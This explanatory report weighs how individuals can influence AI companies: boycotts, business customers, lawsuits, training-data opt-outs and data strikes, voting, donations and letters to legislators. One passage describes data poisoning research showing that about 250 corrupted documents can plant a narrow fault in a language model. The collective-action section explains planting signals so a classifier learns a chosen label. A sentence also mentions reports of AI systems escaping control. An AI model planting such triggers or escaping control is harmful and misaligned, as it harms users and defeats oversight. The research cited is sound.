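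King found his boycotts in national newspapers, so the success rate in his sample overstates a new campaign's chances. The finding about attention is probably more reliable because it compares covered boycotts with one another, but reporters may give more space to a boycott that already looks likely to win.

Facebook's history fits King's account. In 2018 users promoted the slogan #DeleteFacebook after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of them. In a Pew Research Center survey, about a quarter of American adults on Facebook said they had deleted the app from their phone in the previous year. Facebook still ended 2018 with more daily users than it started with, and its revenue rose 37%.

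The 2020 campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, targeted advertisers, who supply nearly all of Facebook's revenue. More than a thousand of them paused their spending in July. Revenue for that quarter still rose 22% on the year before, because Facebook had millions of other advertisers. The company agreed to label some rule-breaking posts by politicians and to hire an executive for civil rights, but it left most of the campaign's demands unmet. These concessions were still larger than the lost sales would explain, as King would predict.

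WhatsApp, which Facebook also owns, conceded faster. In January 2021 it told users to accept new privacy terms by 8 February or lose access. So many people signed up to Signal, a rival messaging service run by a nonprofit, that Signal had an outage. WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May and later dropped its threat to restrict the accounts of people who refused, but it kept the terms. Like OpenAI, it made its concession during the rush and gave protesters less than they wanted.

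Leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving WhatsApp because a user's friends and family don't have to switch too. Anthropic has also added a feature for importing another chatbot's memory of its user. Easy switching makes a boycott easier to start, but it also makes people more able to return when the product they left improves.

### Why business customers weigh more

Both companies earn their billions outside phone apps, where the boycott was most visible, as The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds* notes. Businesses buy many seats at once, and software firms pay for each use of a model inside their own products. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026, reportedly because Anthropic had gained ground in coding and among businesses (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

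A large customer can also negotiate, and a salesperson will want to know why it is leaving. The customer that pressed hardest in this episode was the Pentagon, whose $200 million contract was worth as much as 830,000 individual subscribers pay in a year. Anthropic still turned it down, so being a large customer doesn't guarantee that a company will do what it asks.

Most people have some connection to an organisation that buys AI. QuitGPT's organisers describe one person at the University of Edinburgh who gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an AI contract worth over $1 million a year. That equals about 4,200 individual subscriptions at $20 a month. If the petition had a 1% chance of success, its expected effect on revenue would equal that of 42 cancellations, and the organiser would deserve a good share of the credit. The university might still sign with another AI company.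 An employee who sits on a purchasing committee, or whose manager asks which tool the team should use, may have more leverage at work than as an individual subscriber.

### Where the money goes next

Most people who leave ChatGPT still want a chatbot. QuitGPT recommended Claude and Google's Gemini, along with smaller services such as Confer and Lumo. Switching a subscription from OpenAI to Anthropic moves money from one frontier developer to another.

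How much switching achieves depends on what the customer wants. It helps someone who wants stricter limits on how AI is used, because it rewards the company with the stricter terms and shows its rivals that such terms can attract customers. It has almost no effect for someone who wants development to slow down or speed up, because Anthropic also spends its revenue on training stronger models. Apptopia found that daily use of chatbot apps grew 5% between February and March 2026, so the boycott did not shrink the market as a whole.

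Switching is also an imprecise way to oppose military AI. In the statement that made Anthropic popular with boycotters, Amodei boasted that Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, and he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. A customer who objects to any military use would have to choose a supplier with no military contracts or stop using these products.

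When someone on a free plan leaves, OpenAI may save money for a while, because advertising covers only some of the cost of the computing they use. It loses some data and a possible future subscriber, but mostly it loses a little of the popularity it can show to investors and advertisers.

### Complaints and lawsuits

Complaining without leaving can work when many customers want the same thing and the company can easily provide it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and users who missed GPT-4o objected loudly. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a series of apologies and a strategic retreat. OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back within days, but withdrew it again in February 2026. Any single complaint, like any single cancellation, was unlikely to be decisive.

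A lawsuit is different because a single person can file one and the company must respond in court. If the judge lets the case go forward, the plaintiff can also demand internal documents and question employees under oath. In the formula, the chance that a properly filed suit forces some response is close to 1. The chance that it changes a product is much lower, but it can do so without a million people taking part.

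In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, which offers role-playing chatbots, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Other families then brought similar cases. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended chats for under-18s. By then regulators and legislators were also pressing the company, so her suit was only part of the reason.

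In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, in the first such case against a frontier developer to draw wide attention. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, a claim OpenAI disputes. About a week later OpenAI announced parental controls, and it released them in September. The timing suggests that the suit and the news coverage at least led the company to act sooner.

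State attorneys general can take companies to court over the same harms on behalf of the public. They can demand documents before suing, and ask a court for penalties or changes to a product. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it had endangered children. Residents can complain to their attorney general's office for free and without a lawyer. The office has no duty to act on any one complaint, but a well-documented case of harm can prompt an investigation or become evidence in one already open.

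Few people can sue, however. A plaintiff generally needs a concrete injury and a lawyer willing to take the case, and consumer contracts often require private arbitration. Copyright owners have separate claims over training data. Settlements can also end a case before a court rules on the main question. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the companies were liable.

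## Withholding data from AI training

Besides money, people can withhold their data from AI companies, and they don't have to be customers to do so. Withholding data is easier than giving up a product, since a person can change a setting and keep using the chatbot. It also has much less effect in most cases, because the companies already have so much data.

### Where training data comes from

A language model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. Much of that text comes from the public web. Companies copy web pages with automated programs called crawlers, or download the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying the web since 2008. They add books, computer code and material they license from publishers. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens.

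Later stages of training use less data, but each item is worth more. This data includes answers written by paid experts, users' ratings and conversations, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

### What an opt-out does

| Step | What it keeps out | What happens to earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off training in a chatbot | New conversations | Finished models keep what they learned |
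| Objecting to Meta's AI training (EU and UK) | The person's own posts and photos | Finished models keep what they learned |
| Telling crawlers to stay away from a website | Pages, if the crawler complies | Companies keep the copies they already have |
| Deleting old posts | Anything nobody has copied yet | Archives and finished models don't change |

Companies do not retrain frontier models when one user opts out. When Anthropic began asking consumers in August 2025 whether it could train on their chats, it said that opting out later would not affect finished models or training already under way. A company can apply opt-outs to old data when it trains a new model, but few do. Swiss universities did this for Apertus, a public language model released in 2025, by excluding years-old archived pages from sites that had since barred AI crawlers.

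European data protection law gives people a right to object to the use of their data. Since May 2025 Meta has trained on the public posts of adults in the EU by relying on "legitimate interest", which lets a company use personal data without asking if its reasons outweigh the person's interests. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes Instagram users who filled in Meta's form and received an email approving their objection. Consent is only one of six legal grounds a company can rely on, although Cole writes that European law requires explicit consent. Norway's data protection authority warns that people can opt out but that it is almost impossible to be certain it has worked, according to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026). Other people's posts leave a gap, since a friend who hasn't objected may upload a photo of someone who has.

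Meta does not appear to have published a count of objections, but many more people dislike the practice than are likely to fill in a form. In a YouGov poll of six EU countries, between 73% and 87% opposed training on personal data without permission, even with a later opt-out (Palstra, 2026, *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech*). The campaign group People vs Big Tech commissioned the poll, but majorities that large are unlikely to come from the wording alone. A proposed EU law, the Digital Omnibus, would expressly recognise AI development as a legitimate interest, so the data of people who do nothing would stay in the training set. A rule requiring permission first would keep their data out, and would probably remove far more data than individual objections will.

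In October 2026, complaints led Meta to make small concessions on new terms for business accounts. Meta had changed the terms so that it could train on content from websites connected to those accounts. After the backlash, it delayed the change by three weeks, removed the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to advertising and business products. Cole notes that the revised terms still leave Meta a lot of room. Shareholders have also raised training data in proposals at annual meetings.

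Website owners can use a file named robots.txt to ask crawler operators not to collect their pages, but operators can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, audited 14,000 web domains that feed common training datasets. It found that within a year, new restrictions had come to cover about 5% of the text in one large dataset and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. But TollBit, a firm that helps publishers charge crawlers, found that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

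### Why one person's data hardly matters

Extra data improves a model less and less as the dataset grows. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A and B are constants.

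Only the last term depends on the amount of training data. Someone who has put a million words online has contributed about 1.3 million tokens, or one part in 11 million of the data Meta used to train Llama 3. Removing those tokens would raise the last term by about one part in 40 million.

Removing a large share of the data would also have little effect. If a tenth of the data disappeared at random, the formula's last term would rise by 3%, and if half disappeared it would rise by 21%. But for a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that term makes up only 0.08 of a predicted loss of about 1.82, so removing half the data would raise the loss by roughly 1%. This figure is only a rough guide, because it applies the formula far beyond the range of models Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and because a small change in loss can mean a noticeable change in ability.

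A company can also make up for missing text by training on the remaining text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same data up to four times worked almost as well as training on fresh data.

### How large a data strike has to be

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways the public can use companies' dependence on its data. People can withhold or delete their data (a data strike), feed a system misleading data (data poisoning), or give their data to a competitor.

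The best-known estimates of what a data strike would do come from film recommendations. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, took a million ratings by 6,040 people, deleted the strikers' ratings, retrained the recommender and measured how many of the films people liked still came near the top of their lists. With all the data, the system found 77.4% of them. When 30% of users went on strike, the figure fell by 0.7 percentage points to 76.7%. Removing personalisation entirely would have lowered it by 1.4 points, so the strike destroyed half the benefit of personalisation. A strike by 37.5% of users lowered the system's performance to that of a method from 1999.

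With 20 times as many ratings, a 30% strike destroyed only 37% of the benefit. Most of this loss fell on the strikers, who now got generic recommendations. Other users lost 25% of the benefit in the small dataset but only 4% in the large one, where 77% of users had to strike before the others lost 25%. The 4% figure is probably the better guide to frontier models, because their training data is far larger and a chatbot can answer a newcomer's question without that person's history.

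Vincent and colleagues considered a 30% strike realistic because around 30% of survey respondents had boycotted or deliberately favoured a company. Persuading 30% of one company's users to act at the same time is much harder. At Netflix, it would have meant about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*. Even by its own count, QuitGPT drew well under 1% of ChatGPT's users.

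The simulated strikers also had an advantage over real ones, because the researchers retrained the system without their data, which real companies seldom have to do. Vincent and colleagues cite an American precedent from 2021, when the Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

### Giving data to a competitor

Diminishing returns help people who give data to a small company, because the first data it gets improves its models the most. *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) simulated this for two recommendation systems, an image classifier and a detector of toxic comments. It measured how far the small company could close the gap between the worst performance and the large company's best. With data from 20% of the large company's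 users, the small company closed at least 80% of the gap on all four tasks. With data from 5%, it closed about half. If 30% of users gave their data to the small company, also deleting it from the large one added at most five percentage points.

These models were small enough for a researcher to retrain many times, whereas anyone trying to rival OpenAI also needs billions of dollars of computing. Vincent and colleagues similarly argued about GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, that better public data mostly helps whoever can afford to train on it. Giving data to a competitor may help someone who wants a public or specialist model to succeed but, like switching chatbots, it doesn't help someone who wants all the companies to slow down.

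### Where small groups matter

The scaling formula describes average performance, so it can hide a large effect on one subject. In the film simulations, when half of the women went on strike, recommendations for the remaining women lost about four times as much accuracy as those for men. When half of the under-18s went on strike, recommendations for those who remained lost nine times as much accuracy as those for older users. The pattern was not reliable, since a strike by artists slightly improved recommendations for the artists who stayed.

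A minority language has far fewer speakers and far less text than English, so each speaker supplies a much larger share of what a model can learn about it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered about 300 hours of labelled speech from its community in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and refused to sell them to outside companies. Te Hiku kept control of its recordings, but OpenAI still trained Whisper, the speech model it released in 2022, on 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the internet.

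In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, agreed to supply its content to OpenAI. Some contributors deleted or defaced their best answers in protest, but the site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. The contributors had already licensed their work to the site and could not withdraw it. New questions on the site also fell by about three-quarters between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the end of 2024, yet AI models became much better at programming over the same period.

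People with rare skills have more leverage when AI companies need data that doesn't exist yet. The companies pay doctors, lawyers and mathematicians, often through contractors such as Mercor, to write problems and grade answers. In most professions, the contractor can find another expert if one declines, but it is much harder to replace someone when only 50 people can do the work.

### Coordinated changes to data

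A group can also agree to change its data rather than withhold it. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large such a group has to be. Its members add an unusual signal to their data so that a classifier learns to link the signal with a label they want, such as "highly qualified". For an ideal classifier, the group's success rate S is at least

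$$S \geq 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

where α is the group's share of the data, ξ is how often the signal occurs naturally, and Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the other data favours a different label. If the signal occurs naturally in one case in 10,000, a group with 0.1% of the data can expect at least 90% success. Rare signals need few people because hardly any other data contradicts them.

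Hardt and colleagues tested this on 25,000 freelancers' résumés in more than 2,000 training runs. When participants controlled both the text and the label, they succeeded consistently with under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés in the target category, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, they could get their label onto the model's list of predictions but not consistently at the top.

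These thresholds are far below 30%, but the group achieves something much narrower, a change in how a model treats a particular signal. That may help freelancers who want better rankings, but it doesn't change the company's safety practices or the pace of its training. The résumé model was also tiny by frontier standards, and the researchers assumed that the company would train on whatever data it received.

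Separate groups can interfere with one another. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group's success rate could fall from almost 100% to nearly 25% when a second group was active. Mistakes by participants also weaken a group, and *Sync or Sink* (2025) suggests that organisers may sometimes do better to coordinate a small group well than to recruit more people. A group's absolute size matters as well as its share, according to *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025). *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) points out that real campaigns tend to be fragmented, while most of the theory assumes a single group.

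Data poisoning exploits the same weakness to damage a model. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 corrupted documents could plant a narrow fault in a language model, and that larger models needed hardly any more. But companies look for such data and can delete what they find, in which case the attempt amounts to a very small data strike. Poisoning also depends on deception, can harm other people who use the model, and may break computer misuse laws. It is a poor way to win concessions because keeping it secret means the company never hears the demand.

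### How much companies still need public data

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Companies have found partial substitutes, so people who produce new text gain less bargaining power as the stock runs out than they otherwise would.

One substitute for human-written text is synthetic data, which a model writes for training. Microsoft reported that it made up about 40% of the training mix for Phi-4, a small model from December 2024. Another substitute is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model this way with no human examples of reasoning, and its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. But DeepSeek started from a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens,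 mostly written by people. Frontier companies rarely publish their current training mix, so outsiders can't tell exactly how far their dependence on human-written text has fallen.

Substitutes for withheld data work best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. They work less well for recent events, local knowledge and what people want from an assistant. Private conversations and records of people at work may therefore have become more valuable relative to old web pages. If so, opting out of training in a chatbot's settings withholds data the company values more than an old blog post, though one person's share is still tiny.

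### Suing instead of opting out

Copyright law can apply to data a company has already used. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic over its use of pirated books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringes, so Anthropic had good reason to avoid a trial, and it settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement covered more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers claimed about 91% of them, according to AP (2026).

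The first payment from Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, in late November 2026, was $2,203.56 a book, or about 70% of each award (Faisal, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, 2026). Self-published authors keep all of it. Under the default split, a traditionally published author gets half, about $1,100 at first and nearly $1,600 in total. Anthropic's stock market listing made the last $450 million due within 30 days (Entangled Text, *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*, 2026). Some authors thought the money was small compensation for the threat they see in AI (Veltman, *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, 2026). The judge who approved the settlement rejected objections that it was too low (TechSpot, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final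 court approval*, 2026). The settlement equaled about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Three plaintiffs therefore obtained payment for hundreds of thousands of books, far more than three opt-outs could have achieved. They don't deserve credit for the whole sum, because authors were already suing OpenAI and Meta and somebody else would probably have sued Anthropic before long.

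The suit changed training much less. Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files, but it did not have to retrain or withdraw any model. It was already moving to legal copies in February 2024, six months before Bartz filed, when it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project. It went on to buy and scan millions of printed books. The settlement showed other companies what piracy can cost and may make them more willing to pay for licences. But it left in place Alsup's ruling on training, which lets Anthropic train on any book it has bought without the author's permission.

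## Voting, donating and writing to representatives

Judge Alsup had to apply existing copyright law, but legislators can change it, and voters choose the legislators. Voting takes about an hour. The candidate with more votes wins, and this known threshold makes the chance of being pivotal easier to estimate for a vote than for a cancelled subscription. It is much harder to estimate what the winner will do about AI.

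### The chance that one vote decides a race

In a US presidential election, one vote changes the result only if the voter's state would otherwise be tied and the winner needs that state's electors. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the probability of each condition for every state a week before the 2008 election and multiplied the two. The average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidency. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

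Before the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) wrote that voters in safe states such as Maryland and Oklahoma had effectively no chance of affecting the electoral college result. He still recommended voting there, because the size of a win affects how strong the winner's mandate seems. This effect counts as signalling in the formula.

A race for the House of Representatives is simpler. Suppose 300,000 people vote and the forecast has the two candidates exactly even, with a standard error of 5 percentage points in the margin between them. Five points is 15,000 votes. A bell curve's height at its centre is about 0.4 divided by its standard deviation, so

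$$p \approx \frac{0.4}{0.05 \times 300{,}000} = \frac{1}{37{,}500}$$

or roughly 1 in 40,000.

The chance drops quickly as one candidate pulls ahead. With a 10-point lead it is about 1 in 300,000, and with a 20-point lead it is less than 1 in 100 million. The bell curve probably underestimates the chance when leads are large, so Ord's lower bound is a useful check. If the trailing candidate has a 1% chance of winning, p is at least 1% divided by 300,000, or 1 in 30 million. That bound is still 750 times smaller than the chance in the even race.

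Voters in a safe seat often have more influence in the primary, where the dominant party picks its candidate, than in the general election. Fewer people vote in primaries, and pollsters forecast them badly, so one vote is more likely to decide the result. With 80,000 voters and an even forecast with a 10-point standard error, that chance is about 1 in 20,000.

### What one seat changes in AI law

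For a voter who wants Congress to pass a strong AI safety law, one more sympathetic House member matters mainly if that member gives the voter's preferred party a majority. If the party seems equally likely to win any number of seats from 200 to 270, one more seat has about a 1 in 70 chance of deciding the majority. If a majority raises the law's chance of taking effect by 7 percentage points, the extra seat raises it by about 0.1 percentage points on average.

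A vote in the even race then has a 1 in 40 million chance of bringing about the law. If the law is worth $10 billion to everyone it affects, or about $30 for each American, the vote is worth $250. All these inputs except p are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them:

| How much the seat raises the law's chance | Law worth $1 billion | Law worth $10 billion | Law worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
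| 1 in 100 | $250 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $25 | $250 | $2,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2.50 | $25 | $250 |

The highest value is 10,000 times the lowest, and nobody has good evidence for choosing among them. In a seat with a 20-point lead, every figure would be about 3,000 times smaller, so $250 would become 8 cents.

A voter who thinks the law would do harm can use the same table to value a vote for the other candidate. Voters can also be wrong about which candidate would make better AI law. If a voter is 60% sure, the vote's expected value is only a fifth of the figure in the table, because the 40% chance of doing equal harm cancels out most of the 60% chance of doing good.

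Some seats matter much more than average because of who holds them. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53 as a state senator, and Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. A legislator who drafts bills and recruits colleagues to support them can affect AI law without casting the deciding vote. Both men ran for Congress in 2026.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

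Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats changed hands, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats could end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 House seats.

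Candidates talked about AI far more than in any earlier election, and mostly about data centres. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes several similar lines, including one from Sherrod Brown, who won in Ohio and told supporters on election night, "I do not work for data centers". Republicans used the issue too, and a super PAC that Trump backs attacked Democrats over their ties to data centres.

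Three groups of political funds spent heavily on AI. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, describes their backers and results:

| Funds | What they want | Main backers | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, and one federal law that overrides state laws | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won mostly in safe seats |
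| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Defeat for candidates friendly to the AI industry | AI company employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Every candidate they targeted lost |

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from its founding donors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October 2026. By then it had gone a quarter without a new donation, and Brockman had withdrawn $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. It finished the election with a little over $20 million unspent. By Gage's count, funds on the industry's side spent $27.9 million on races and the funds opposing them spent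 $44.4 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

These results are weak evidence that the money changed anything. Of the nine candidates Gage names as funded by Public First, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost, so party seems to have mattered much more than funding. The groups that targeted industry-friendly candidates claim 11 wins out of 11. But Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so there were only ten candidates, and nine of them were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. Gage also warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

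Win rates can also mislead because funds choose where to spend. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency fund that Leading the Future took as its model, reported winning about 92% of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the fund had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Sledge found that AI funds had put 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races by late October.

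Hashim judges that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures (voters rejected data centres in nearly all of those measures). The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI touched on issues that did determine votes, such as the economy and corruption. The two views are therefore closer than they look, since if AI made voters angrier about electricity bills, it could have moved some votes without being anybody's main reason for voting.

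### Why popular rules can wait for years

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of voters in an October 2026 New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. The economy came first, with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem.

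Pollsters use the word salience for how prominent an issue is in people's minds, as distinct from what they think about it. Low salience helps explain why a popular rule can fail to become law. A legislator who votes against AI regulation loses few supporters if those who disagree choose candidates based on the cost of living, whereas an industry fund may spend millions against a legislator who votes for it.

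Poll results depend heavily on how the pollster asks the question. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but someone can truthfully say that while ranking three other issues above AI. The open-ended question is the better guide to how many people would switch parties over AI, while the exit poll may be a better guide to what candidates think they can safely ignore.

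Even half a percent of voters can matter if they act together. In the even House race, that is 1,500 people. If they all vote for the same candidate instead of splitting evenly, they have about a 4% chance of deciding the result. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, has similarly said that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compare AI to gun safety and abortion, which were never among the top five issues for most voters but have blocs large enough to swing elections.

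Public attention to AI can also change quickly. Concern about AI surged in September 2026. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) attributed the surge partly to warnings from AI company employees and reports of AI systems escaping control. A letter or donation that would have had little effect in August may have had more in October, when campaigns were looking for something to say about AI.

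### What a donation buys

Americans can vote only where they live, but they can donate to candidates in any district, so a voter in a safe district can support a candidate in a close race elsewhere. Federal law capped individual donations to a candidate at $3,500 per election in 2026. If a campaign in the even House race gains one vote for every $100 it spends (an invented figure), the maximum donation adds 35 votes and has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of deciding the race.

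Extra money gains fewer votes once a campaign has plenty. The most expensive AI contest of 2026 was Bores's June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores finished second. Adding $100 to Public First's $15 million probably changed very little.

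Leading the Future didn't gain much electorally from his defeat either. It spent $8 million to keep out one supporter of regulation, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The spending may still have frightened other legislators, which was part of its purpose, but Hashim thinks members of Congress will fear the industry's funds less after November.

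Donations seem to help people get meetings. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) describes an experiment that Kalla and Broockman ran with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. The group asked 191 congressional offices to meet about a dozen of its members from each district. All of these members had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices, chosen at random. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices.

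Chance determined which offices knew, so the difference can't be explained by donors having more in common with the legislators. But the experiment measured who got a meeting, not whether anyone changed a vote, and it covered one party and one bill. Jeff Smith, a political scientist who once served in the Missouri Senate, studied outcomes there and found that campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect, while contacts from constituents seemed to have a substantial one.

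### Writing to a legislator

Two experiments on state legislatures provide the best evidence about those contacts. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University studied a campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire, in which supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of legislators. The emails raised support on the critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, though each legislator received only about three on average, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of this research. Such a large effect from so few emails is less surprising given that a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

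In the other experiment, Bergan and Rick Cole arranged phone calls to Michigan legislators about a bill. Legislators who received calls were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support it, regardless of their party or how competitive their district was (Bergan 2015). They got 22, 33 or 65 calls, and 65 worked no better than 22. The sample was too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that the first couple of dozen callers may have more influence than the next forty.

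Neither experiment involved Congress, a bill about AI or an issue with a well-funded opposition. Each concerned a single bill far less prominent than AI is now. Congressional offices also receive much more mail than the offices in the experiments. They received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and perhaps receive twice that today. Lucy Page, an economist, cites a survey in which 23% of Americans had contacted a politician in the past year. If people on both sides write in similar numbers, their letters may largely cancel out.

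*Writing Your Representatives* scales the results up by population and assumes that Congress is twice as hard to influence as its size alone suggests. On that model, changing the outcome of one vote in Congress takes about 2.2 million messages, with a plausible range from 810,000 to 17 million. Changing one in Michigan's legislature would take about 17,000 messages, and the article's cost figures imply roughly 120,000 for California's.

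One message to Congress would then have about a 1 in 2.2 million chance of changing the outcome of a vote on a bill. That is about 18 times the chance that one ballot in the even House race brings about an AI law, using the middle row of the earlier table. The comparison understates the value of voting, because a bill that passes one vote in Congress may fail at a later stage, and a member of Congress votes on hundreds of bills. Still, writing has a clear advantage for people in safe seats, where a ballot is much less likely to decide the race but the representative's staff read the mail.

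How people make contact probably matters as well. Senior congressional staff told the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies Congress, that in-person visits influence them most, followed by individual messages, then lobbyists, then form letters. Staff had a reason to flatter constituents, so their ranking of the ways constituents make contact is more believable than their claim that visits and individual messages influence them more than lobbyists do. Still, four field experiments with lobbyists in state legislatures found no significant effect on legislators' positions, so that claim may not be entirely flattery.

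### The fight over state AI laws

The clearest recent test of constituent pressure on AI came in 2025. In May, the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Few people had noticed the clause, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she would have voted against the bill if she had known about it. When the bill reached the Senate, state attorneys general of both parties, 17 Republican governors and child-safety groups opposed the clause. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, asked its supporters to take action against it.

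Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a compromise that would have blocked state laws for five years. She abandoned it about a day later and proposed removing the clause. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The timing fits the view that public pressure helped, as does the contrast between the House, which passed the clause before it drew much attention, and the Senate, which rejected it afterwards. The House was voting on a whole budget, though, so the comparison is imperfect. Blackburn said she wanted to protect children, artists and conservatives from large technology companies. Her state has a big music industry and had passed a law in 2024 to protect singers' voices from AI imitation. These are constituents' interests, but the musicians and their lawyers were better organised than most people who write letters.

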